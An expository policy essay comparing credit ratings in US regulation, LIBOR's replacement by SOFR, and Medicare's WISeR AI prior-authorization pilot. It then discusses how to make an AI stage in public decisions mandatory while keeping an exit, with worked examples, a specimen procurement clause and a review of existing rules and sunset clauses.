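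In section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, Congress gave every federal agency one year to review its regulations, remove references to credit ratings, and substitute whatever standard of creditworthiness the agency thought appropriate. Another part of the Act made rating agencies legally liable if they let a borrower quote their ratings in a prospectus, so the rating agencies refused permission. But an SEC rule still required sellers of asset-backed securities, such as bundles of car loans, to disclose ratings in the prospectus. Sellers could no longer comply, and the market for new public offerings froze. On 22 July, the day after President Obama signed the Act, SEC staff told Ford's finance company that it could leave the ratings out, and they later extended this exemption indefinitely. The market recovered quickly only because SEC staff had the authority to waive the requirement.

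The permanent changes to the rules took far longer than a year. The SEC removed ratings from its test for simplified registration of securities in 2011. Bank regulators rewrote their rules on investments and capital in 2012 and 2013. The SEC removed ratings from its 1975 brokerage rule at the end of 2013 and from its money market rule in 2015. It did not remove them from Regulation M, which restricts trading by firms that are selling new securities, until June 2023.

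Regulators had trouble replacing credit ratings. Banks must now judge for themselves whether a borrower has an adequate capacity to pay, though they may still consult ratings. The regulators wrote a formula for many securitisations, and for loans to foreign governments they used risk classifications from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, another outside body. One exception in the SEC's Regulation M used to depend on a rating agency's grade, but an issuer's bonds now qualify if a credit-risk model puts the issuer's chance of default over the next year below 0.055%.

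Replacing a tool can also change the policy. State insurance regulators, whom section 939A doesn't cover, stopped relying on bad ratings for mortgage securities in 2009 and hired the investment firm PIMCO, and later BlackRock, to estimate losses instead. *Regulatory Reform and Risk-Taking* (2013), by Bo Becker and Marcus Opp, reports that by 2012 insurers had to hold $3.73 billion of capital against these securities, about four fifths less than the $19.36 billion the old system would have required. The regulators had also changed the capital formula, so the new loss estimates account for only part of the reduction.

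Reliance on ratings fell much less than the number of references to them in federal rules. State regulators still use ratings to set insurers' capital requirements for most ordinary bonds. Fund managers' mandates, bond indexes and loan contracts also refer to them, and the three largest agencies still account for more than nine in ten of the outstanding ratings from registered agencies. In March 2020, when the Federal Reserve had to decide quickly which companies' bonds to buy in the pandemic, it chose those that major agencies had rated investment grade as of 22 March. The Fed broke no rule, because Section 939A concerns regulations and these were the terms of an emergency programme. It presumably used ratings because no other test that covered hundreds of companies was ready that week.

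### LIBOR

LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, was an estimate of what large banks paid to borrow from one another without collateral. Every working day, a panel of banks stated the rate at which they thought they could borrow. The administrator threw out the highest and lowest quarters of the answers and averaged the rest. A company might borrow at "three-month LIBOR plus 2%" so that it and its bank didn't have to negotiate the going rate every quarter. Few laws required anyone to use LIBOR, but if a contract cited it, the interest payment could not be calculated without it. At the end of 2020, dollar LIBOR alone was used in contracts with a face value of more than $200 trillion, most of them derivatives.

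The bankers who supplied the figures worked alongside traders who gained or lost money depending on them. Suppose sixteen banks answer and the middle eight answers are averaged. If one of those eight banks raises its answer by 0.02 percentage points and stays in the middle, the average rises by an eighth of that, or 0.0025 points, which is worth about $312,500 on $50 billion of three-month contracts. Traders at several banks asked for such changes. During the financial crisis, some banks also understated their borrowing costs to avoid looking weak, and the Wall Street Journal questioned the figures in 2008.

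The scandal broke fully in June 2012, when Barclays agreed to pay British and American authorities about £290 million. Fines on all banks eventually totaled roughly $9 billion. Several traders went to prison, although in July 2025 the UK Supreme Court quashed the best-known conviction, that of Tom Hayes, because the trial judge had misdirected the jury.

None of this was enough to end LIBOR. A British government review under Martin Wheatley recommended in September 2012 that the authorities repair it, partly because so many contracts depended on it. A new administrator took over in 2014, under a regulator's supervision. But banks had largely stopped borrowing from one another in this way. Andrew Bailey, then head of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), gave an example in a speech on 27 July 2017. For one combination of currency and loan length, about a dozen banks submitted a rate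 every working day, but together made only fifteen relevant transactions in all of 2016. Better supervision could make the banks' submissions more honest, but the banks would still have to guess because they had so few transactions to base a rate on.

Bailey announced in the same speech that after the end of 2021 the FCA would no longer persuade or compel banks to submit rates. Many of the banks wanted to stop, so market participants understood that LIBOR would probably end.

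#### Contracts that could not change themselves

Many contracts had a fallback clause, but their drafters had planned for only a day or two without LIBOR, perhaps because of a computer failure. A typical clause required someone to telephone several banks for quotes and, if that failed, to use the last published rate. If LIBOR ended permanently, the banks would have no reason to answer, and a floating-rate bond would become a fixed-rate one for its remaining life. The parties could agree to a better clause, but changing the interest rate on an American bond usually required the consent of every holder.

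Derivatives were easier because most used standard terms from one trade body, the International Swaps and Derivatives Association. In October 2020 the association published a protocol that any firm could sign. If both parties to an old contract had signed, the new fallback applied to that contract without renegotiation.

The Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR) replaced dollar LIBOR. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York calculates it from actual overnight loans backed by US government debt. SOFR is usually lower than LIBOR was, because a lender with collateral takes less risk. To keep one side from gaining at the other's expense, the association added to SOFR the median difference between the two rates over the previous five years. For three-month LIBOR this was 0.26161 percentage points, so a loan at LIBOR plus 2% became a loan at SOFR plus 2.26161%.

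In March 2022 Congress passed the Adjustable Interest Rate (LIBOR) Act for contracts under American law that nobody could amend before LIBOR ended. If a contract had no fallback, or one that named neither a replacement rate nor a person to choose it, the Federal Reserve's SOFR-based rate replaced LIBOR by law. Congress also cancelled clauses that relied on polling banks. Where a contract let somebody choose the replacement, the Act protected that person from lawsuits if they chose the Federal Reserve's rate. A contract that already named a workable alternative, such as a bank's prime lending rate, kept it.

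Regulators also allowed more time. Most versions of LIBOR stopped at the end of 2021, as Bailey had indicated, but the main dollar versions continued until 30 June 2023 so that more old contracts could expire. Even after the last banks stopped submitting dollar rates, the FCA made the administrator publish "synthetic" one-, three- and six-month dollar LIBOR. These were SOFR-based rates plus the fixed margin, published under LIBOR's name for contracts that Congress couldn't reach. TLS 1.3 similarly presents itself as version 1.2. LIBOR ended on 30 September 2024, when the last synthetic dollar rates stopped.

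LIBOR will still affect some old loans for decades. Their interest includes a margin derived from the gap between SOFR and LIBOR before 2021, and part of that gap came from the banks' own guesses.

### What WISeR makes compulsory

Traditional Medicare, the US public insurance scheme mainly for people aged 65 and over, usually pays for treatment without requiring doctors to get approval first, a step known as prior authorization. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, an exception, began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It applies to treatments such as steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and, in some states, skin substitutes for wounds. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Medicare Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model* (2025) describes it as one of the largest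 expansions of prior authorization in traditional Medicare's history.

A doctor who plans one of these treatments can request *prior authorization* by sending the patient's records to a private contractor and waiting for its answer. Or the doctor can treat the patient first and submit the claim, which the same contractor reviews before Medicare pays (*prepayment review*). Prior authorization is therefore optional, but a doctor who wants payment can't avoid the contractor. The companies that normally process Medicare claims still issue the payment or refusal, but they must follow the contractor's decision. GAO's *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's audit office, therefore concludes that WISeR effectively transfers decision-making authority to the contractors.

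WISeR requires approval for payment but not for treatment. After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request as often as necessary and ask to discuss it with another clinician. The doctor can also provide the treatment anyway and appeal after Medicare rejects the claim. But a patient who can't risk having to pay the bill may have to go without the treatment.

The requirement to use AI applies to the contractor rather than to each decision. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications* (2025), from the federal agency that runs Medicare, asks contractors to improve the process with technology such as AI, machine learning or "algorithmic decision logic", which could be a fairly simple program. Its terms don't make an approval invalid if no AI system has read the file. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued CMS for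 documents about the pilot. According to records it obtained (EFF, 2026), the Ohio contractor Innovaccer told CMS about a month before the launch that its software was not ready and that it would approve every request automatically until it was.

Software may approve a request by itself, but a clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal. This requires human review where a mistake could deprive a patient of treatment, and early figures from Texas suggest that it has some effect. The Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026), citing the Washington Post, reports that about 62% of requests there were approved at first and 84% after a physician's review. Physicians therefore approved about 22 of every 38 requests that had at first failed. The figures can't show whether they were right about the other 16. EFF argues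 that a clinician offers real protection only if they have enough time to evaluate each request and the authority to override the AI, according to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*.

### How the contractors earn money

CMS pays ordinary claims processors for the cost of their reviews, but it pays a WISeR contractor a share of what Medicare saves when a request doesn't lead to a paid claim. *WISeR Under Scrutiny*, a summary of EFF's lawsuit by the law firm Crowell & Moring, puts the maximum share at 20%. *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, from HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter that campaigns against the pilot, puts it at 25%.

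Suppose the average payment for a treatment is $2,000, the contractor's share is 20%, and Medicare refused 3% of such claims before the pilot. CMS deducts that 3% when calculating the contractor's payment, since it would have saved that money anyway. A refusal that stands earns the contractor $2,000 × 0.97 × 0.20 = $388, and an approval earns nothing. If the doctor wins an appeal, CMS takes the $388 back. If doctors successfully appeal three in ten wrongful refusals, each wrongful refusal still earns the contractor about $272 on average, before the cost of handling repeat requests.

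CMS has several ways to discourage wrongful refusals. It pays only once for repeated refusals of the same treatment within 120 days. It also audits decisions, lowers payments for poor quality, and can expel a contractor. But according to EFF, the records show that low quality scores reduce payments by only 5–10%. In the example, a contractor with the largest reduction would still earn about $349 for each refusal that stands. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that CMS's actuary warned of "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible".

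In a research letter in *JAMA*, Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the six pilot states with the rest of the country. In the first six months, spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0% relative to other states, and the other targeted treatments fell by 19.5%, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). Neprash said they can't yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Some patients may also have been waiting for a decision when the study ended.

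Medicare also had a simpler way to save most of the money. Skin substitutes accounted for 83% of national spending on the treatments WISeR targets in 2024, largely because their average price had risen by 820% in five years, according to *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (2026), by the health-policy research group KFF. On the day WISeR started, CMS introduced a fixed national price for skin substitutes, which it expects to cut spending on them by nearly 90%. The fixed price works without anyone reading patients' files, but it replaces only part of WISeR's purpose because it can't stop unnecessary injections.

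### The attempts to end WISeR

CMS could end the pilot most easily, because it created the pilot through a notice rather than a statute. It has postponed two of the treatments but has otherwise tried to make the contractors perform better. CMS confronted four of the six contractors in letters from the first three months, which became public on 27 October 2026, according to *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* (Hanson, 2026). Newsweek journalists produced that article with an AI assistant. Genzeon in New Jersey had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, when its limit was three. Zyter in Arizona had sent no decision letters at all. CMS questioned the pattern of refusals at Virtix in Washington, and threatened to withhold Innovaccer's payments because its online portal was late.

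Genzeon accepted responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed a compressed start-up schedule and said its clinical reviews were unaffected. The letters don't show what happened to individual patients, but hospitals in Washington State said in an April survey that approval alone took four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two. According to EFF, Virtix refused more requests than it approved in the first three months. CMS later took formal corrective action against Virtix, but the law firm Parker Poe (2026) points out that CMS's findings concerned timeliness rather than the accuracy of the AI.

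In September 2025, before the WISeR pilot launched, the House Appropriations Committee voted to ban spending on it, but negotiators left the ban out of the final Act. The committee, which has a Republican majority, voted again to end the pilot on 9 June 2026 (Olsen, 2026, *House committee takes step toward blocking Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*). That bill stalled, and Congress passed a temporary spending law that left WISeR running.

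Opponents also tried the Congressional Review Act, which requires federal agencies to send new rules to Congress before the rules take effect. Congress can then cancel a rule by a resolution that a Senate minority can't block. The health department had not submitted WISeR because it considered the notice only guidance. In December 2025, four Democratic senators asked GAO for its view, and on 12 May 2026 GAO decided that the notice was a rule. It reasoned that doctors in the six states had no real choice about taking part, and that the new reviewers, their technology and how they earn money could change which claims Medicare pays.

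GAO's finding allowed a vote on cancelling the pilot but did not suspend it. The Act bars courts from reviewing agencies' failures to comply with it, and most courts have read that bar broadly. On 16 July the Senate voted 46–50, along party lines, against taking up the resolution to cancel WISeR (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). Even if the resolution had passed both chambers, it would have needed either the signature of the president, whose administration had launched the pilot, or enough votes to override his veto.

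EFF sued only to obtain records, not to stop WISeR. Those records have given opponents better arguments but have not so far changed the outcome. The temporary spending law expires on 11 December 2026, and Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January, so the next spending bill is the most likely place for another attempt. CMS still plans to expand the pilot, according to TechTarget. A planning document from June 2025 listed cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances among the possible additions.

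### What the three cases have in common

| | Credit ratings | LIBOR | WISeR |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the tool entered the rules | An SEC capital rule in 1975, which other regulators copied | Private contracts, mostly by habit | A CMS notice, under its power to test new ways of paying |
| What revealed the problem | Enron, then the mortgage crisis | Press reports and the Barclays settlement, then the lack of real transactions | Complaints, surveys and released records; the accuracy of refusals is still unknown |
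| Who could remove it | Congress, and each agency for its own rules | The FCA for the rate; the parties or legislatures for contracts | CMS, or Congress with the president's signature or a veto-proof majority |
| What replaced it | Banks' own judgement, formulas and other models | SOFR plus a fixed margin | Nothing yet; the ordinary claims processors are still in place |
| How long removal took | Thirteen years from the Act to the change in Regulation M | Seven years from Bailey's speech to the last synthetic dollar rate | Still running in November 2026; due to end on 31 December 2031 |
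| What remained | Ratings in state rules, private contracts and emergency programmes | The fixed margin in old contracts | Not applicable yet |

Proof of a serious fault was not enough to remove any of these tools. Congress acted on credit ratings nearly nine years after Enron, and the authorities first tried to repair LIBOR. The evidence against WISeR is weaker because nobody has yet established how many refusals were wrong, so the pilot's survival is less surprising.

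A deadline worked better when the person who set it controlled the supply of the tool. Once Bailey said that the FCA would stop supporting LIBOR, a bank that did nothing risked holding contracts that no longer worked. A federal agency that missed Congress's one-year deadline on ratings faced no comparable loss, and its old rule kept working because the rating agencies stayed in business. This helps explain why reliance on ratings continued after rules stopped referring to them. Abolishing the rating agencies wouldn't necessarily have been better, since investors would still have needed some way to compare thousands of bonds.

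The successful replacements also needed someone to deal with other people's documents. The derivatives protocol changed contracts between all the firms that signed it, and Congress dealt with many of the contracts that nobody could amend. Section 939A had no equivalent for state insurance rules or fund managers' mandates.

WISeR has hardly any of these dependencies. Ordinary claims processors still handle the same treatments in the other 44 states, so CMS could probably return to the old procedure within months, though hospitals that hired staff for the extra paperwork would have wasted some money. The pilot continues mainly because those who could end it have chosen not to. That makes it a poor example of lock-in so far, since the Senate majority may think it is worth continuing.

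If nobody acts, WISeR ends in 2031, whereas ratings and LIBOR would have continued. But the law that lets CMS test a payment model also lets the health secretary extend and expand it by regulation, without a new vote in Congress. To do so, the secretary must find that the model saves money without harming care, and the chief actuary must certify the savings. By then, several more states and many more treatments could depend on the contractors, and the ordinary claims processors may no longer have the staff to take the work back.

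## When should an AI stage be mandatory, and how can the rule keep a way out?

Medicare could probably leave WISeR without much trouble, but the officials who wrote credit ratings into their rules planned no exit, and LIBOR's fallback clauses covered only short interruptions. An institution can plan its exit before it requires an AI stage. The case for requiring one is strongest where officials would otherwise have a reason to avoid the system. Even there, the lack of a workable exit can make an otherwise worthwhile requirement a bad choice, but an exit that is too easy lets dishonest officials avoid the check.

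### Why require the system at all?

The city could buy its bid-scoring system and let each panel decide whether to use it, so the city needs a separate reason to make the score compulsory.

Consistency is the usual reason to make an AI stage mandatory, because officials often treat similar people very differently. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) compared judges within the same American immigration courts. In Miami, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%. If a system is optional, some officials will use it and others won't, so the result will still depend on who handles the case. But requiring officials only to hear the system's advice may not help much either, since Kentucky's judges all received the same recommendation and responded in different ways. Consistency also doesn't require AI, since clerks with a published points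 table would treat like cases alike.

A compulsory check also covers the people who would skip a voluntary one. A panel member who has promised a contract to a friend won't ask for an independent score. Benjamin Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007) reports a related field experiment on more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. Normally the government audited about 4% of projects. When it told villages that an audit was certain, the share of spending that engineers couldn't account for fell by about 8 percentage points. The auditors were human, but officials might react the same way to an AI system that they expect to catch them. Edi Rama's argument for Diella depends on officials reacting this way.

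Corruption may not be the main problem, though. In *Active and Passive Waste in Government Spending* (2009), Oriana Bandiera, Andrea Prat and Tommaso Valletti examined what Italian public bodies paid for standard goods. They attributed 83% of the estimated waste to causes that benefited no official, such as poor skills and red tape. A mandate that adds paperwork to stop a few dishonest officials could cost more than it saves.

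The remaining argument is that a mandatory stage makes promises easier to believe. A firm from another region will spend €40,000 on preparing a bid only if it expects fair treatment. The council can promise to follow the published criteria, but once the bids arrive it will be tempted to favour a large local employer. Economists use the term *time inconsistency* when a promise that was sensible to make is no longer attractive to keep. If the council can't depart from the score in an individual case, firms have more reason to trust its promise, and more may bid. Governments use the same reasoning when they let an independent central bank set interest rates.

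These arguments are stronger for some tasks than for others. Mackenzie-Gray Scott sorts public tasks by how much they vary and by whether an error could interfere with someone's human rights. He considers AI most suitable for routine tasks whose errors are harmless or reversible, and unsuitable for varied tasks whose errors are serious. Routine tasks with serious errors are the most complicated, because reviewers stop looking for mistakes in a system that is nearly always right. His scheme is about whether to use AI at all, but it is also a reasonable guide to whether to require it. A city could safely require software to check that each bid contains the necessary documents, because a bidder can quickly send a missing page. Requiring a score before anyone can pay Maria's carer's allowance is much riskier.

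A mandate can also apply in only one direction. The agency could let a high score approve a claim automatically and send every other claim to an official, who could still approve it. This would speed up the easy cases, and an error about night care wouldn't by itself deprive anyone of money, but it would do less to stop an official from paying a friend.

### Binding oneself and binding others

The philosopher Jon Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) is the classic account of self-imposed limits. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast beforehand. Elster calls this *precommitment*, which means doing something now that makes it more likely one will act in a certain way later. It makes sense because Ulysses knows in advance which of his future wishes to distrust. A council that requires a score before it knows who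 will bid is in a similar position.

Elster became more doubtful about applying this idea to politics. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he cites the historian Jens Arup Seip's remark that in politics people never try to bind themselves, only others. A council that adopts a two-thirds rule mostly binds later councils, whose members may differ from it in their values rather than in their strength of will.

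A council may properly require its own procurement officers to use an AI stage, since instructing them is part of its job. Consistency, compulsory checks and fair treatment of bidders are all reasons to do so. These reasons give much less support to a rule that stops the next council from changing that requirement.

Ulysses also knew when the danger would end, so his crew could untie him once the ship had passed the island. A council usually doesn't know how long an AI system will remain better than the alternatives. Elster discusses weaker devices too, such as delays and added costs, which make a tempting choice harder without ruling it out. They suit an institution that distrusts its officials' impulses but is also unsure of its own judgement.

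### What an exit is worth

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analyzed the decision whether to develop a wilderness. If people leave it alone this year, they can still build next year, but once they have built they can't restore it. A planner who compares only average costs and benefits will build too readily, because preservation also lets people decide later, when they know more. This is true even if the planner doesn't mind risk.

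Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). In one of their examples, a factory costs $1,600 to build and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $200 today, and next year the price will move permanently to $300 or $100, with equal probability. At 10% interest, building now has an expected value of $600. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth about $773, so the firm should wait even though the factory looks profitable today.

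Waiting is less useful to the city, because the best way to learn how a system scores its bids is to use it. The city can instead adopt the system and keep a way out. Suppose, with invented figures in millions of euros and no interest, that a system has a 70% chance of working well and yielding 10 a year, and a 30% chance of working badly and costing 20 a year. The rule lasts five years, and after one year everybody knows which kind of system it is. If the city can't leave, the expected value is

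0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × (−100) = 5.

If it can leave after the first year at a cost of 10, a bad system costs 20 for that year plus 10 for the exit:

0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × (−30) = 26.

The exit is therefore worth 21 million at the time of adoption, even though the city will probably never use it. Each extra million in exit costs lowers this expected value by 0.3 million. If leaving costs 80 million, the exit is worthless, because four more years of losses would cost the same.

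A cheap exit also makes more systems worth trying, which gives supporters of AI in government their own reason to want one. Without an exit, the city should adopt the system only if its chance of working is above two thirds, but an exit that costs 10 lowers that threshold to 37.5%.

The value depends heavily on how soon the city discovers the truth:

| When the city learns whether the system works | Expected value if exit costs 10 | Exit is worthless if it costs at least |
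|---|---|---|
| After year 1 | 26 | 80 |
| After year 2 | 20 | 60 |
| After year 3 | 14 | 40 |
| After year 4 | 8 | 20 |

Removing a required AI stage tends to get harder and more expensive each year, so a problem discovered late has had longer to do harm and is also harder to fix. The OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* advises governments to notice weak signals early, before processes become "established, and thus expensive and difficult to shift".

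The example favors exits by assuming that people act on what they learn, unlike the Finnish agency that stood by its chatbot. But Dixit and Pindyck show that when leaving is expensive and conditions may improve, a firm should accept some losses before leaving.

### An exit that a corrupt official could use

The calculation so far assumes that only honest people use the exit. Suppose instead that a corrupt official might get a *working* system removed after the first year because it keeps rejecting a friend's bids. The city would then lose four years of benefits and pay for the exit, for a total loss of 50. The system works in 70% of cases, so if the chance of such abuse in those cases is *q*, the expected value falls by 0.7 × 50 × *q* = 35*q*.

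The council could choose a harder exit that requires an outside report and two votes six months apart. If using this exit lowers the value by 40, honest councillors can still use it in time, and the corrupt official can't, then its expected value is 29 − 0.3 × 40 = 17.

| Chance that someone abuses the easy exit | Easy exit (costs 10) | Harder exit (costs 40) | No exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 26 | 17 | 5 |
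| 10% | 22.5 | 17 | 5 |
| 25% | 17.25 | 17 | 5 |
| 40% | 12 | 17 | 5 |
| 60% | 5 | 17 | 5 |

The harder exit is better once the chance of abuse is above about 26%. Some public bodies surely exceed that, but a council should have evidence that it is one of them. Corrupt people can also profit from a *bad* system. If they have a 50% chance of blocking the harder exit, its value falls from 17 to 11, and it is then better only if the chance of abuse is above about 43%.

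A council can avoid much of this dilemma by making it almost impossible to exempt a single contract from the score, but fairly easy to suspend the system for all contracts. Someone who wants to steer a contract to a friend needs to avoid the score for that contract, probably soon, whereas a council that no longer trusts the system wants to stop using it for everything. A suspension that covers every future tender but no current one would do little to help someone rig an award next week.

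### A specimen clause

The clause below is an invented example for the city's ordinance.

> 1. The city may not sign a contract worth more than €1 million until a qualified system has scored every bid. A system qualifies if it has passed the test in Schedule 1 within the past twelve months.
>
> 2. If no qualified system can complete a score within five working days, three officials drawn by lot must score the bids by hand. Their scores have the same legal effect as a qualified system's.
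>
> 3. The council may suspend or repeal paragraph 1 by the same majority that adopted it. A suspension covers every tender announced after the vote and no tender announced before it. Paragraph 2 then applies.
>
> 4. The city owns the bids, scores and logs, and must hold a complete copy in a format another supplier can read. The supplier must keep each version that produced a score available until the time for appeals has passed.
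>
> 5. The city must keep a contract with a second supplier, whose qualified system runs on a different underlying model.
>
> 6. Each year, officials must score a random tenth of tenders by hand before they see the system's scores. The city auditor must publish the comparison.
>
> 7. For two weeks each year, on dates the auditor chooses, the city must switch the system off and score bids under paragraph 2.
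>
> 8. Paragraph 1 lapses after five years unless the council readopts it at least three months after the auditor has reported on paragraphs 6 and 7. Paragraph 2 applies from the day it lapses.

The opening paragraph specifies a function and a test rather than a product. Because the test determines which systems the city can use, the council should have the auditor write it, keep the test cases secret from suppliers and limit how often a supplier may retake it.

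The hand-scoring procedure begins when no system "can complete a score", which includes cases where the software is online but can't open a tender file. Giving the officials' scores the same legal effect as a system's protects the award in court, but it doesn't change the road fund's grant form or the insurer's contract, which the city would have to negotiate separately.

The clause requires the same majority for removal as for adoption, so a minority of councillors can't keep a system that the rest reject. A suspension can't affect firms that have already prepared bids, but this means current tenders must finish under a system that the council no longer trusts. The council could let the auditor, who awards no contracts, order hand scoring for those tenders as well.

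The paragraph on records lets the city take its data to another supplier. Mackenzie-Gray Scott would also have the state keep "model artefacts". The state could do this with a small scoring program or a published model, but the owner of a leading commercial model is unlikely to hand it over. If the supplier rents its model from OpenAI, it can promise to keep a version available only for as long as OpenAI does.

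A second supplier protects the city against a bankruptcy, a government order or a sudden price rise. If each system is down 2% of the time and the failures are unrelated, both are down at the same time 0.04% of the time. The clause requires the suppliers to use different models because, if both rent the same one, one suspension can stop both. The second contract will cost money every year, and a supplier that rarely gets work may not keep its system up to date.

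Scoring some tenders by hand keeps the officials in practice and gives the city an early chance to learn whether the system works. With 20 tenders in the sample, the officials have a 64% chance of seeing at least one case of a fault that affects 5% of tenders, though they still have to recognise it. In the worked example, learning after one year instead of three whether the system works is worth 12, so that is roughly the most the city should pay to find out early.

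The annual shutdown is the only test of hand scoring with real awards. The supplier and the procurement office shouldn't know the dates in advance, because they could then schedule the difficult tenders for another week.

### What existing rules require

US federal agencies buy AI under memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, which Russell Vought, director of the White House budget office, issued in April 2025. It covers contracts from tenders issued since 30 September 2025 and older contracts renewed since then, but not national security systems. The OECD added an entry on the memorandum, *OMB AI Acquisition Guidance (M-25-22)* (2026), to a catalogue of AI policies in July 2026.

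The memo requires some protections and only recommends others. Contracts *must*, where applicable, contain terms against vendor lock-in, such as knowledge transfer, portable data and models, and rights to code produced under the contract. Agencies *must* run their independent evaluations on data they have chosen themselves, which the vendor should not have access to. But Vought only encourages agencies to make vendors return to an earlier version when a new one performs badly. Agencies *should*, "where practicable", decide on criteria for "sunsetting" a system, such as a change in costs or performance. This is weaker than a sunset clause, because use of the system doesn't end automatically if the agency does nothing. The memo also has no provision for keeping a way to do the work without AI.

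A newer contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the US government, took effect on 19 October 2026. It is a temporary departure from GSA's ordinary rules, ahead of formal rulemaking. According to Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026), the clause lets the government suspend its use of a language model at any time. The supplier must report, within seven days, any material change that makes the output noticeably more biased or less accurate, or weakens the model's safeguards. An update that only gives flood risk more weight might not count. A March draft also required "open and standard" data formats, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions*.

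If the government ends a contract because the supplier is at fault, the clause caps the supplier's liability for decommissioning the system at 25% of the affected order's value. If the order is worth $4 million and decommissioning costs $3 million, the supplier would pay at most $1 million and the agency would pay at least $2 million. The right to suspend is also limited. If a statute makes an AI score a condition of every decision, the agency can switch off the model but then can't lawfully decide anything.

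The EU's Data Act, whose switching rules have applied since September 2025, gives customers of cloud services the right to switch suppliers. It probably covers most AI systems that a supplier runs on its own cloud. The supplier can require no more than two months' notice. It then normally has 30 days to complete the switch, or up to seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible. It must keep the service running during the switch, and the customer then gets at least another 30 days to retrieve its data. Suppliers may charge no more than the switch costs them, and from 12 January 2027 they may charge nothing.

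These rights cover the customer's inputs and outputs but not the supplier's trade secrets, so a customer who switches can't take the model. Suppliers are also exempt from several duties, including the ban on switching charges, when a service is built mainly for one customer. This exemption could easily cover a bid-scoring system built for a single city. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing the rules further for customised services under older contracts. Even if data transfer is free, the customer still has to pay for retraining staff and amending twenty other documents.

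Canada's directive on automated decisions comes closest to addressing Maria's problem. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's text from before June 2025 required departments with proprietary systems to obtain and safeguard every released version of the software. The government also kept the right to test those versions for an audit or court case and to let outsiders examine them. With such a right, Maria's expert could rerun her claim on the version used to refuse it. Amendments of 24 June 2025 strengthened the requirements on transparency, senior officials' accountability, testing and monitoring, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

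European financial regulation has stricter exit requirements. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, banks and insurers must have exit plans for outside technology that supports critical functions, test those plans sufficiently, and review them periodically. A city that requires an AI stage has no obvious reason to plan its exit less carefully than a bank that buys one voluntarily.

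### Do these safeguards work?

A sunset clause can decide whether an AI stage survives when people don't care much about it. Suppose that 12 of the 30 councillors support the stage, 10 oppose it and 8 abstain, and that any decision needs 16 votes. Opponents can't repeal the stage and supporters can't renew it, so it continues unless it has a sunset clause. Mackenzie-Gray Scott proposes such clauses for public AI systems that pose a high risk to human rights. He expects them to encourage suppliers to keep their systems lawful and effective, since systems that fail might not be reauthorised.

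However, legislatures often renew temporary laws almost automatically. Britain passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act in 1974, after the Birmingham pub bombings, and kept successive versions in force for more than 25 years. The US Congress created a temporary tax credit for research in 1981, extended it 16 times and made it permanent in 2015. The legal scholar Rebecca Kysar argues in *The Sun Also Rises* (2006) that expiry dates in tax law can make lobbying worse, because firms have to seek renewal every few years and politicians can ask them for support each time.

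Sixteen surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act were due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress made fourteen of them permanent in 2006 and repeatedly extended the other two, one of which the government had used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Those two expired in March 2020, more than eighteen years after the Act became law, when the House, the Senate and President Trump couldn't agree on another extension.

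Sunset reviews of whole agencies have a similarly mixed record. Colorado introduced them in 1976, and 35 other American states followed within about five years. According to Richard Kearney's survey *Sunset* (1990), a dozen had repealed or suspended their laws by 1990, partly because the reviews took a lot of time and money. Texas kept its system and gave it a permanent professional staff. Since 1977 the state has abolished roughly forty agencies outright and moved the work of about fifty more elsewhere. This suggests that an expiry date works better when someone independent has to produce evidence before the vote.

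Even good evidence may not be enough if the institution can no longer work without the system, because the council will renew the scoring whatever the auditor says. The specimen clause therefore makes the expiry date depend on the hand-scoring procedure, and the council votes on renewal only after the city has practised it.

A fallback procedure that exists only on paper is unreliable. In *Implications of Electronic Health Record Downtime* (2018), Ethan Larsen and colleagues studied 76 reports of patient safety problems while hospital record systems were down. In 46% of the reports, the hospital either had no procedure for working without the system or didn't follow it. Only 28% described a procedure that staff had carried out successfully. Safety reports overrepresent failures, so these figures don't show how hospitals usually cope. However, hospitals have unusually strong reasons to prepare.

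Google deals with the same problem by causing outages on purpose. Its book *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) describes an internal service called Chubby, which failed so rarely that other teams built software that couldn't run without it. If Chubby has had too few real failures in a quarter, its engineers now take it down. Teams that depend on it too heavily find out while the engineers can restore it immediately. However, Google controls nearly all of the affected software, and these outages don't expose it to lawsuits over lost tenders.

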